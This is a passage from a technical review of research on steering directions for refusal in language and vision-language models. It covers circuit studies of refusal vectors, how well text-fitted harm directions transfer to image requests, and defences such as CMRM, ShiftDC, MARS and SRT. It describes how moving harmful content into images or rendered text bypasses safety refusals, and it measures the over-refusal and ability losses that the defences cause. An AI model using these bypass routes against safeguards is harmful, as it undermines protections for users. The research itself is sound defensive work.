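In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) looked for the shared response inside the model. They compared three refusal vectors: a difference in means, a vector trained to make refusals likely, and a vector trained to favour refusals over compliant answers. Applied at the same layer, the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. They then estimated how much each connection between the later components contributed to the steering effect, and kept those that contributed most as a circuit.

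In the three models studied, 8 to 11% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the difference-in-means vector's effect. In the two models for which the other vectors were trained, the circuits for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10%. Adding the difference-in-means vector made the models refuse 97 to 100% of harmless Alpaca requests, as one would expect if the response hardly depends on the input.

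Cheng and colleagues also found a reason the response might be close to linear. An attention head determines which earlier tokens to read from, and separately what information to copy from them. When they froze the first part at its unsteered values, steering lost only 9% of its effect on average, compared with 64% when they froze the second. If which tokens the head reads from, and how strongly, stays fixed, the steering vector passes through a fixed matrix, so its direct contribution to the head's output is the same vector for every input, apart from its scale. However, the MLPs are not linear, and steering lost 45% of its effect when they were shielded from the vector's direct effect.

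This is good evidence that quite different vectors can act through the same circuits, but all three vectors came from the same prompts. Comparing the circuits for vectors from different datasets would directly test whether shared circuits explain transfer.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) state the linear argument formally in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If a matrix J converts small changes in an activation into changes in the output, and Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. They conclude that behaviour alone can never identify a unique steering vector. The algebra is correct for a single prompt, but J varies between prompts, so the two vectors have the same effect on every prompt only if Jv₀ = 0 for every prompt's J.

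Their experiments support the argument only weakly. Adding random vectors at right angles to a steering vector barely changed traits such as formality and politeness, but the random vectors had length 1, which may be too short to matter next to the steering vector. Two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 also had similar effects. If the model responded linearly, vectors pointing in largely opposite directions would more likely have opposite effects, so perhaps neither vector did much.

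In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) report evidence that refusal is not a single response. In Gemma 2 9B, they compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. Removing 250 learned features associated with harmful requests cut refusal of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Removing 250 features associated with questions about the model cut refusal of those questions from 100% to 35% but left refusal of harmful requests at 95%.

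The two sets of features also mattered at different depths, so Khindkar and Povarova infer that there are two separate circuits rather than two detectors that feed a common one. But in a late layer, removing the features for harmful requests also weakened refusal of questions about the model, which could indicate a common final stage. The experiments used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, so the evidence for either account is limited.

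Their steering experiment shows more clearly that the response has several parts. When they added the harm direction to questions about the model, it still refused, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size never produced more than 2.2. The later layers' response to an added direction therefore includes both whether the model refuses and the reason it gives, and a constant g for refusal wouldn't capture the reason.

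A direction can also detect a concept well but steer the model poorly. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, most domain-specific truth directions raised the odds of the correct answer, by about 5% on average. The general direction, which detects truth well, lowered the odds by about 7%. The effects are small and the questions were all factual, which favours directions fitted on facts, but a direction that detects a concept well across datasets clearly need not be one the model uses.

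### Which explanation do the results favour?

A shared encoding of harm is one possible source of s. Wording, overlapping data and refusal could each produce one too, and a shared response could make steering transfer with hardly any s at all. They predict different observations:

| Explanation | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| The model encodes harm in the same way everywhere | The direction ranks successful jailbreaks above harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, on data from unrelated sources |
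| The datasets share wording | Transfer falls to the level of a text-only classifier once safe and unsafe prompts have similar wording |
| The datasets overlap | Cosines and transfer fall once the two fits have no harmful or harmless source in common |
| The direction captures refusal, not harm | The direction ranks wrongly refused harmless requests above successful jailbreaks |
| Later layers share a response | Steering transfers even between datasets where a probe along the same direction does not |

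Tests with rewritten prompts and text-only classifiers showed that shared wording accounts for much of the transfer of probes. Shared wording poorly explains why steering transfers between languages, because English and Bashkir prompts share few words. But translation preserves topic and tone, so it doesn't remove every superficial cue.

Overlap between datasets is a more serious problem than most papers acknowledge. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful prompts for fitting from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and their harmless ones from Alpaca. Wang et al. and Ivanova used translations of the same prompts, and Cheng and colleagues used the same collections plus HarmBench. Any peculiarity of Alpaca therefore shifts every difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction and becomes part of s. This makes agreement between these papers weaker evidence than it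 would be if their data were independent. But overlap can't fully explain the transfer. Son and colleagues found similar directions for two kinds of refusal that had separate controls, and Tsatsos's probes beat the text-only classifier on a dataset from a different source.

Whether a direction captures refusal or harm depends on where researchers fit it, and most fit it at the end of the chat template, where the refusal signal is strong. Zhao and colleagues reported that refusal directions are more consistent across risk categories than harm directions, which also implies a larger s for refusal. The Bashkir result fits this too, since the harmful prompts were the same as in English and the main thing missing was refusal. That result isn't decisive, because Qwen also separated harmful from harmless prompts much less clearly in Bashkir and may just be worse at processing the language.

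Some encoding of harm still seems to transfer. Tsatsos trained his probes on base models, so they probably didn't succeed by detecting a refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from activations at the end of the user's instruction, before the refusal signal forms. It was 75% accurate on persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. A detector that tracked only refusal would do badly on jailbreaks that suppress refusal.

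The results suggest that probes transfer partly because datasets share wording and partly because the model's encoding of harm overlaps across them. The balance between the two varies by model. Steering seems to transfer because later layers respond to a refusal signal in much the same way across inputs, although the evidence on circuits doesn't yet compare datasets. Both explanations involve linearity, but linearity isn't the reason a direction from one dataset works on another in either. Even if a vector from one dataset makes a model refuse requests in another, a probe along that vector may not detect which of those requests are harmful.

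## Does a direction found in text still work when the request contains an image?

A direction fitted on text can still make a model refuse when the request includes an image, but it is much less reliable for recognising which image requests are harmful. The image may shift the activations so that unsafe requests still score higher than safe ones but no longer reach the refusal boundary. Moving the activations back along a known direction can correct this. The image may instead prevent the model from representing the harm, so that safe and unsafe requests get similar scores. The same correction can't then separate them, because the activations don't contain the distinction.

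### How much refusal is lost?

Zhang and colleagues measured the loss on 972 paired requests from MM-SafetyBench. One version of each request is plain text. In the other, the image supplies the harmful part, typically by naming an activity that the text asks for instructions on.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused with an image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30% | 4% |
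| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69% | 47% |

Refusal fell by 31.6 percentage points on average in the four open models, and by 26 and 22 points in the two closed ones.

The models might have refused less simply because they couldn't interpret the image versions. The researchers used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to judge whether the two versions of each request had the same intent, and both judged that at least 97% of the pairs did. This check is weak because the judges received only the text part of the image version. In a more convincing check, an average of 92% of the open models' non-refusing replies engaged at least partly with the original request. The models had therefore mostly identified what the user wanted. They may still not have represented the requests as harmful, since a model can explain how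 to install hidden cameras in private spaces without doing so.

The loss also depends on the kind of image. Zou and colleagues counted how often five models answered harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase. LLaVA-1.5-7B did so for 49% of the requests when they were given as text, 45% with a generated picture of the subject, and 69% with an image of the written words. In all five models, images of written words raised the rate by 19 to 25 points, while generated pictures changed it by less than 5 points in either direction.

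D'Incà and colleagues tested five recent models on HADES, a set of harmful images with written cues inside them, keeping the images the same and changing only the text. The models refused 77 to 97% of the requests when the text was openly harmful, but only 17 to 65% when it neutrally asked how to perform the activity named in the image. Both versions contained an image, so its presence can't explain the difference. Most comparisons between text and image requests both add an image and move the harmful words out of the typed text. Moving the words seems to cause much of the drop in refusals.

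### Text probes on image requests

Zou and colleagues tested whether directions found in text still detect harm when a request contains an image. They made a text version of each image request by replacing the image with a caption written by a multimodal model. They then trained linear probes on the text versions at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, two early multimodal models.

In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate on held-out text but only about 60% accurate on image requests. They classified about 95% of the safe image requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

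Moving the text probe's threshold would not have helped much, even though a displacement towards "safe" could produce this pattern by making that threshold too high. Probes that the researchers trained on the image requests themselves could learn their own threshold and direction, yet they reached only about 65%. The models may have encoded the harm non-linearly or at the image's own tokens, but the last token carried little linear information about it, which suggests that these two models often failed to detect harm in images.

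The researchers emphasise that the image displaces the model's activations. They measured the modality shift (the average activation with the image minus the average with the caption) and compared it with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The cosine was above 0.7 for unsafe requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. A cosine of 0.7 means about half of the shift's squared length lies along this one direction, which is a lot for a change that must also encode the picture's content.

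Failure to register harm could produce the same result, though. Let u be the average activation for unsafe requests and s the average for safe ones. The shift for unsafe requests then has two parts:

u_image − u_text = (s_image − s_text) + [(u_image − s_image) − (u_text − s_text)]

The first part is a displacement that safe requests undergo too. The second is the change in how far unsafe requests lie from safe ones. If the model doesn't detect harm in images, u_image equals s_image, and the second part becomes s_text − u_text, which points towards "safe". A high cosine could therefore come from either the shared displacement or the lost separation. Measuring the shift on safe requests alone would isolate the displacement, and subtracting it from the shift on unsafe requests would give the lost separation.

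The blank-image test is better evidence of displacement. When the researchers added a blank image to harmful text requests, the activations also moved towards "safe", and the model answered some of the requests. All the harmful content was still in the text, so the image's presence must account for at least some of the shift. It is less clear how much the shift contributes to ordinary failures, because the correlation between the two rests on only four sets of requests, and the researchers defined two of those by whether the model refused.

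### Pushing image requests along the text direction

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the text direction still controls refusal. They took 50 safe image requests per model and pushed their activations by the same distance in three directions:

| Push | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "unsafe, refuse" | 78% | 68% | 92% | 82% |
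| In the opposite direction | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| At right angles | 4% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of these harmless requests that each model refused. The high figures in the first row partly reflect the size of the push, which the researchers set to the median needed to make 20 safe image requests flip to refusal. One would expect about half of similar requests to flip at that size, though 20 requests may have given only a rough estimate of the boundary. The comparison between rows is more informative, because a push of equal size in the other two directions had little effect. The refusals therefore don't come from disturbing the activations in general.

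Pushing activations at right angles to the safety direction is a fairly weak control, because an arbitrary vector mostly points along directions in which activations barely vary. A stronger control would push along a direction in which the activations for image requests vary a lot, after removing its component along the safety direction.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanism learned from text remains intact when a request includes an image. Their experiment supports this for the later part of the mechanism, where the model turns a high score into a refusal. As with transfer between text datasets, the later layers seem to respond to the direction similarly whatever the input. But all the test requests were harmless, so the experiment can't show that a harmful image raises the score.

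### A shared direction with separate boundaries

The researchers estimated the refusal boundary separately for text and images. If τ is the median push needed for one kind of request and s is the average safe activation of that kind, an activation h lies inside the boundary when

(h − s) · d − τ > 0

They then counted how many unsafe requests lay inside:

| Model | Text requests inside | Image requests inside |
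|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 89% | 52% |

These shares roughly match the refusal rates in the first table, which suggests that the boundary is meaningful. But they are totals for each model, so we can't tell from them whether the requests inside the boundary are the ones the model refused.

According to Zhang and colleagues, text and image requests share a direction but not a boundary, because the push needed to cause refusal differs. Elsewhere they describe the boundary derived from text as still valid for images. The two descriptions are compatible if we remember that τ is a distance from a typical safe request, not a fixed position. Suppose the model refuses everything that scores above 4.5, and that safe and unsafe text requests average 2 and 7, as in the two-dimensional example at the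 start. An image could then have either of these effects:

| Case | Safe average | Unsafe average | τ | Averages after a push of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 7 | 2.5 | – |
| Image displaces everything by 3 | −1 | 4 | 5.5 | 2 and 7 |
| Model registers less of the harm | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 and 7 |

With displacement, τ more than doubles even though the model's threshold hasn't moved. A push of 3 restores the scores the requests would have had as text. In the last row, the same push makes the model refuse the average safe request as well as the average unsafe one. Before the push, the unsafe average is 0.5 below the threshold in both image cases, so we can't distinguish the two failures by counting requests inside the boundary.

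A pure displacement would leave the distance between the safe and unsafe averages the same for images as for text, so comparing the two distances would help show whether anything else changes. In the score distributions that Zhang and colleagues plot, unsafe image requests lie much closer to safe ones than unsafe text requests do, so their models seem to lose some of the harm signal in addition to any displacement. Comparing s · d + τ for text and images would show whether the model's own threshold also moves. If the two values match, text and images share one boundary, and typical safe requests start at different distances from it.

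### Safe images can also score high on refusal

Results from newer models seem at first to contradict the idea that images move activations towards "safe". D'Incà and colleagues asked Gemma3 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL 3.5 8B to caption safe and unsafe pictures. They steered with a refusal direction fitted on text, using a rule that amplifies each activation's existing component along it:

h′ = h + α(h · d)d

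An activation with a positive score moves towards refusal, and one with a negative score moves away. At most layers, the models refused more of the unsafe pictures than the safe ones, so the text direction carried over to some extent. But steering at layer 10 of Gemma3 made the model refuse 96% of the safe pictures. At the layer the researchers examined most closely in that model, both safe and unsafe pictures had large positive components along the refusal direction, so amplifying these would push both groups towards refusal.

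The apparent contradiction with Zou and colleagues' result may come from using different reference points. They compared each image request with its text version, while D'Incà and colleagues measured scores from zero. If safe and unsafe text requests average 2 and 7 and every image request scores about 4, all the images score positively on refusal, yet the unsafe ones have moved towards "safe" relative to text. The two groups also used different models and tasks. A positive score also doesn't mean the model will refuse. Without steering, the three models refused at most 0.5% of the safe pictures and 11 to 18% of the unsafe ones.

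D'Incà and colleagues then subtracted the average activation for randomly coloured images, which contain no recognisable subject. Afterwards, the unsafe pictures lined up with refused text and the safe ones with answered text. They measured separation as the average cosine with the refusal direction for unsafe pictures minus the average for safe ones, and it rose in all three models.

Subtracting a constant vector can't add information about harm, because it changes every score by the same amount. But it does change cosines, as in the two-dimensional example at the start. Let d now be (1, 0), and suppose an unsafe picture has activation (12, 50) and a safe one has (10, 50). Their cosines with d are 0.23 and 0.20, which are hard to tell apart. After we subtract (11, 50) from both activations, the cosines become 1 and −1, although the scores still differ by 2.

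The difference between safe and unsafe pictures must therefore have been present but obscured by a large component common to all images. This is good evidence that newer models represent some unsafe content along the text direction and that images shift that representation. It doesn't show how well the direction separates individual pictures, which AUC would measure better. The task also matters, because the user only asked for a description of pictures with unsafe subject matter, which is different from asking for help with something harmful.

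### Does the content of the image matter?

If the displacement comes mainly from the presence of an image, changing the image's content should leave the safety direction much the same. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this prediction in Qwen3-VL-8B. Before each harmful request, the model solved an unrelated visual puzzle with a tool that returned an image. The researchers fitted a direction using the difference in activations between runs that ended in a safe answer and runs that ended in an unsafe one. They then replaced the tool's image with smiling people, a crashed car, plain black, plain white or random noise.

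The original direction still had an AUC of 0.914 on the runs with replaced images. Directions fitted separately on the six versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.983.

This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. Only the puzzle image changed, while each harmful request kept its own image. The versions also appear to share the same 202 harmful requests, so any peculiarities of those requests would raise both the AUC and the cosines. The researchers also did not fit the direction on text. Their result shows that an irrelevant earlier image hardly affects the direction, but replacing typed harm with pictured harm would be a much harder test.

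The steps before the request mattered more than the content of the returned image. When the model answered directly, without using the tool first, adding a direction fitted on direct answers reduced harmful answers from 37% to 24%. Adding the direction from the tool runs reduced them only to 35%, a change smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Using the tool also lowered harmful answers from 34% to 22% in the main comparison, so an extra image in the conversation doesn't always weaken refusal.

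### When the harm comes from text and image together

Some requests become harmful only when the model combines the text with the image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies requests with innocent text. In one, the user asks for tips on swapping the components of a "mechanical item", and the picture shows a pistol. In others, neither the text nor the image is unsafe alone. For example, a user asks for a slogan for a challenge to eat "all of them" in 24 hours, and the image reveals that "them" means over a thousand burgers.

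In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the harm, but to only 53.3% when the harm was visual. In 37% of the 200 failures the researchers read, the model ignored the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but raised no safety concern. In the pistol example, it corrected the user, saying the item was a firearm, then gave general advice on swapping its parts. The model can evidently recognise an object without identifying the request as harmful.

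In another test, they paired each of 300 images with two requests that had the same intent, one worded in openly harmful terms and the other in neutral terms. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions had similar activations along an axis for their general meaning, but the openly harmful version lay much further towards refusal. Both versions used the same image, so a shift caused by adding the image can't explain the gap. The neutral wording must have produced a weaker harm signal in the model or a weaker link from that signal to refusal.

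Attention patterns suggest that the model may miss visual harm because little attention goes to the harmful part of the image. In the layers where steering had the largest effect on refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text when the harm was explicit and the model refused. When the harm was visual and the model failed to refuse, harmful image tokens received only 3.0% of the attention to the image. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because an image often takes up hundreds of tokens and the dangerous object may cover only a few. They also come from refused text requests and unrefused image requests, so comparing image requests that the model refused with those it answered would better show whether low attention goes with failure to refuse.

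### Which failures can a push along the direction correct?

If an image shifts the scores of safe and unsafe requests along the safety direction but leaves the two groups separated, adding a constant vector along that direction can return them to the correct sides of the boundary. If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, adding the vector can increase refusal of unsafe requests only by making the model refuse safe ones just as often.

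Zou and colleagues designed a defence to remove the modality shift, and its results are consistent with this limit. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B, unsafe answers fell only from 47% to 43% on SIUO, a benchmark where the text and image are each harmless on their own. On HoliSafe, a similar benchmark, unsafe answers rose from 57% to 86%.

However, the limit applies only to the information available where the push takes effect. Even if the last token contains no sign of harm, the image's tokens might, and later layers could retrieve it. Xiao and colleagues found signs of this when they fitted directions pointing from failed image requests to refused text requests. Adding such a direction just before the layers that most strongly affect refusal raised the refusal score much more for risky image requests than for harmless ones. The increase would have been equal if the later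 layers had responded linearly and in the same way to every input, so those layers seem to have used some remaining difference between the two groups. That difference may not be harm, because the risky and harmless requests came from different benchmarks and the researchers chose the layers where the effect differed most.

After the direction was refined by training, unsafe answers on SIUO fell from 47% to 20%, and attention to harmful image tokens increased. This qualifies the claim that pushes can correct only displacement. A push in an earlier layer may sometimes help the model detect harm it would otherwise miss, but no push can recover a dangerous detail that the image encoder has already lost.

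## How do defences correct the shift that images cause?

Most of these defences estimate how an image has shifted a request's activation, then undo the part of the shift that keeps the model from refusing. The simplest subtracts the whole shift. Some correct only the component along a safety direction d, which, as before, points towards "unsafe, refuse". Others adjust the activations only of requests that already score as unsafe, or learn the correction by training. All of them reduced unsafe answers in their designers' own tests, but some lowered general ability in certain models, and one made the model less safe on certain requests.

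### Subtracting the whole shift

Liu, Shang and colleagues, in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, introduced CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), which doesn't use a safety direction at all. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a request twice, once as text alone and once with a meaningless image, such as a blank one. Record the last token's activation at every layer.
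2. Subtract the first activation from the second to get the shift v. The sample-level version does this for each new request. The dataset-level version collects the shifts from many requests in advance and keeps their main direction (the first principal component).
3. When the request arrives with its real image, replace the last token's activation h at every layer with h′ = h − αv.

(In one equation the paper reverses the sign of v but still subtracts it, which would double the shift instead of removing it. The derivation makes clear that the version above is the intended one.)

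The method needs no labels for safe and unsafe requests, but it assumes that a real image shifts the activation by about the same vector as a meaningless one. The dataset-level version uses principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average first. That would remove the common shift and leave only the variation around it, so this version makes sense only if one skips that step.

The main test used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests with harmless pictures. Llama 3.1 8B judged the answers, and these are the shares it found unsafe:

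| Model | Text only | With picture | Dataset-level CMRM | Sample-level CMRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9% | 61.5% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7% | 31.8% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 4.1% | 57.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Like the earlier blank-image test, this is good evidence for displacement, because the text states the harm in full. Subtracting a shift measured with meaningless images removed most of the damage. The shift also transferred between datasets. When Liu and colleagues measured it on VLSafe alone and applied it to 330 text jailbreaks paired with ordinary photographs, unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 22% to 6%.

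The same choice of data limits the result, because the researchers never tested CMRM on requests where the harmful content is in the image. Some of the "safe" answers also only express confusion. Asked how to hurt people with skis, LLaVA-1.5-7B replied "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean" under the sample-level version at α = 1. The dataset-level version at α = 2 produced "I am not sure about something". Scores on two tests of general ability, LLaVA-Bench and ScienceQA, fell by at most 2.2 points at the recommended strength. The researchers didn't separately measure how often the models refused harmless image requests.

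### Removing only the part along the safety direction

Subtracting the whole shift may also discard what the model has learned from the picture. ShiftDC, by Zou and colleagues, therefore divides the shift in two and removes only one part:

1. Collect safe and unsafe image requests, replace each image with a caption, and fit d on these text versions.
2. For a new request, have the model describe the image with the request in mind.
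3. Run the model on the request with the caption and on the request with the image. Call the two activations h_cap and h_img, and let m = h_img − h_cap.
4. Remove the component of m along d:

h′ = h_img − (m · d)d

The rest of m stays, on the assumption that whatever the picture contributes apart from safety lies at right angles to d.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, d was (0.6, 0.8), the refusal boundary was 4.5, and a typed request for a pipe bomb had activation (4, 6), which scores 7.2. Suppose a user instead asks "How do I build this?" with a picture of a pipe bomb. If a caption replaces the picture, the activation is again (4, 6). With the picture, it is (7, 0), which scores only 4.2. This is below the boundary, so the model answers.

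- The shift m is (7, 0) − (4, 6) = (3, −6).
- Its component along d has size 3 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.8 = −3, so as a vector it is −3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.8, −2.4).
- The remainder is (3, −6) − (−1.8, −2.4) = (4.8, −3.6), which is at right angles to d.
- The corrected activation is (7, 0) − (−1.8, −2.4) = (8.8, 2.4), which scores 7.2.

The model now refuses, and the activation keeps the rest of m, (4.8, −3.6). Subtracting all of m would have given (4, 6), the activation for the caption alone.

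It is no coincidence that the corrected score matches the caption version's. Since d has length 1,

h′ · d = h_img · d − m · d = h_cap · d

ShiftDC swaps the image request's safety score for the score the request gets when a caption replaces the image. This is more powerful than a constant correction because the caption can supply the missing signal when the model fails to recognise harm in a picture but would recognise it in words.

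ShiftDC also depends on the caption. If the caption in the example had left out the bomb and its version had scored 2, ShiftDC would have lowered the score from 4.2 to 2 and made refusal less likely. This may be why Xiao and colleagues found that ShiftDC increased unsafe answers on HoliSafe requests that are harmful only in combination. They also found that it raised unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B from 33% to 42% when the text was openly harmful and the picture harmless. A poor caption is a less obvious explanation for that result. Perhaps the image had raised the refusal score in this newer model and ShiftDC removed the increase, since it removes shifts in either direction.

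In the original tests on older models, ShiftDC reduced the share of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered without a stock refusal phrase from 62% to 9% on FigStep, and from 69% to 40% on MM-SafetyBench requests with images of written words. The 40% is an average over 13 scenarios. In the eight that the researchers list separately, such as fraud and hate speech, the share fell to between 5% and 15%. If the average weights all 13 scenarios equally, the share in the other five must still average about 88%. By the same calculation, the model answers about 92% of the requests in those five even as plain text, so there was little refusal for ShiftDC to restore.

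ShiftDC hardly changed general ability. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.4 with it on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about pictures, and 30.5 without it. ECSO, a defence that replaces the image with a caption when the model judges its own answer unsafe, scored 25.4, so keeping the image seems to matter. ShiftDC raised false alarms by at most 1.6 points, but that figure covers only everyday questions that don't look dangerous. ShiftDC also needs a caption and a second pass through the model for every request.

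### Moving the origin and pushing one way

MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), by D'Incà and colleagues, needs neither captions nor unsafe images. It fits d on text alone, from MaliciousInstruct prompts that the model refuses and 100 Alpaca prompts. It then works as follows:

1. Average the activations for 128 randomly coloured images, and call the result n.
2. For a new request, compute the centred activation c = h − n.
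3. If c · d is zero or negative, leave the request alone.
4. If c · d is positive, measure the distance from c to the text average for refused prompts and to the one for answered prompts. Let ρ be the shorter distance, and push the activation by that much: h′ = h + ρd.

The published formula multiplies the positive part of the projection by a strength that is inversely proportional to it, so the two cancel and leave the rule in step 4. A request that scores barely above zero therefore gets the same kind of correction as one that scores far above it. Step 3 acts as a linear classifier whose threshold is the average score of a coloured image.

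The distance ρ is meant to keep the activation within its usual range, but it is a loose limit. Suppose the two text averages lie at 0 and 5 along d, and an image's activation lies at 1 along d but 10 units from both averages in a direction perpendicular to d. Its distance to the nearer average is √(1² + 10²), or about 10, so the push moves it to about 11 along d, more than twice as far as the average refused prompt.

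MARS applies the push at one layer, to all tokens, and only while the model produces the first token of its answer. To choose the layer, it adds up three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the layers:

- the cosine between d and a second direction, fitted on HarmBench and another 100 Alpaca prompts
- the accuracy with which the two original text averages classify the prompts behind that second direction
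- how far the safe prompts among them fall on the correct side of the midpoint

The first measure makes similarity between two datasets' directions one of the criteria for choosing a layer. Both directions are fitted using Alpaca, so Alpaca's peculiarities inflate their cosine similarity. This matters less for ranking layers than for judging how similar the directions really are.

When the researchers left this measure out, the rule chose the same layer in both Qwen models and a different one in the other three. In Gemma3, the new layer lowered the score on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures, from 26.6 to 19.6. Molmo2 refused fewer unsafe pictures at its new layer (58% instead of 68%). InternVL 3.5 refused more unsafe pictures (96% instead of 70%) but also more safe ones (22% instead of 10%). Agreement between text datasets therefore helps find a layer where the direction also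 works on images, but it doesn't improve every result.

The table shows refusal rates and MMMU-Pro scores before and after the researchers applied MARS. The pictures come from ViSU, a collection of safe and unsafe images that the models had to caption. The videos show unsafe content and come with innocent-sounding requests.

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused | Unsafe videos refused | MMMU-Pro score |
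|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | – | 26.5 → 26.6 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 34.8 → 34.8 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 39.3 → 39.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 35.6 → 24.5 |

Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe pictures but lost nearly a third of its MMMU-Pro score, which shows the risk of measuring over-refusal on only one task. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal, which understates the loss.

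Re-centring was essential in some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99% of the safe pictures and 97% of the unsafe ones, presumably because nearly every image scored above zero. Re-centring with eight coloured images worked almost as well as with 128. Subtracting one vector is a linear approximation, so it may not always remove the effect of the image.

Steering every layer at once was worse than steering one. With every layer steered, Gemma3 and Molmo2 refused less than 1% of the unsafe pictures, and their general ability fell. CMRM, by contrast, worked best when it corrected every layer. The difference makes sense if CMRM undoes a displacement at each layer, while repeated pushes along d add up and take the activation far outside its normal range.

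MARS can also work when the text model is poorly aligned. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 MaliciousInstruct prompts, but a direction fitted on those 33 raised refusal of unsafe ViSU pictures by 28 points.

### Learning a push that acts on risky requests

MARS decides explicitly which requests to push. SRT (safety-awareness representation transfer), by Xiao and colleagues, adds the same vector to every request and relies on the later layers to respond differently to risky and harmless ones. The search for that vector has three stages:

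1. At each layer and template token, subtract the average activation for risky image requests that the model answered from the average for openly harmful text requests that it refused.
2. Add each resulting vector to risky image requests and to harmless ones. Keep the vector that raises the refusal score much more for the first group than for the second.
3. Refine this vector v₀ by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights.

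The second stage selects a layer just before those where steering affects refusal most. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest effects begin around layer 19, and layer 16 is one of the more selective layers. Steering in the later layers makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

The refinement measures how much a vector v disturbs a chosen later layer:

E(v) = |h_later with v − h_later without v| / |h_later without v|

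The loss has four parts. On risky requests, it penalises v if E or the refusal score falls below its value under v₀. On harmless requests, it penalises E and any change in the model's next-word probabilities. This is meant to keep the vector's effect on risky requests and reduce it on harmless ones.

Although adding a fixed vector is a linear operation, SRT depends on later layers that don't respond linearly and uniformly to every input.

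SRT needs multimodal safety data. Xiao and colleagues used 300 requests from VLSBench, which pairs innocent text with unsafe images, and all 217 harmless questions from MM-Vet. These are the shares of unsafe answers before and after:

| Model | VLSBench | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | HoliSafe, unsafe image with innocent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% → 1% | 29% → 8% | 43% → 23% | 92% → 64% |
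| Gemma-3-12B | 69% → 3% | 32% → 1% | 69% → 20% | 97% → 65% |
| InternVL2-8B | 76% → 16% | 43% → 20% | 70% → 45% | 92% → 59% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 89% → 12% | 43% → 1% | 78% → 35% | 100% → 91% |

The VLSBench results are biased in the defence's favour because the vector was fitted on that benchmark. When the researchers instead fitted it on SIUO, where neither the text nor the image is unsafe alone, still only 3% of answers on VLSBench were unsafe for both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. This is better evidence of transfer between kinds of multimodal risk. The high figures for HoliSafe are partly due to its scoring, which checks for refusal phrases and so counts a helpful warning without one as unsafe.

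MM-Vet can't show whether SRT preserves general ability, because all its questions were used in training. On MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2,389 with SRT and 2,390 without it, while Gemma-3-12B fell from 2,111 to 2,084. The share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to SIUO that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the model didn't just refuse everything. None of these tests covers harmless image requests that look dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

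Much of the effect was already present before refinement. Qwen3-VL-8B gave unsafe answers to 47% of SIUO requests with no defence, 25% with v₀ alone and 20% after refinement. Refinement made Gemma-3-12B less safe but improved its general ability. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 11% with v₀ to 23% with the refined vector, while its MM-Vet score rose from 56.0 to 62.3.

### Training image requests to cross the boundary

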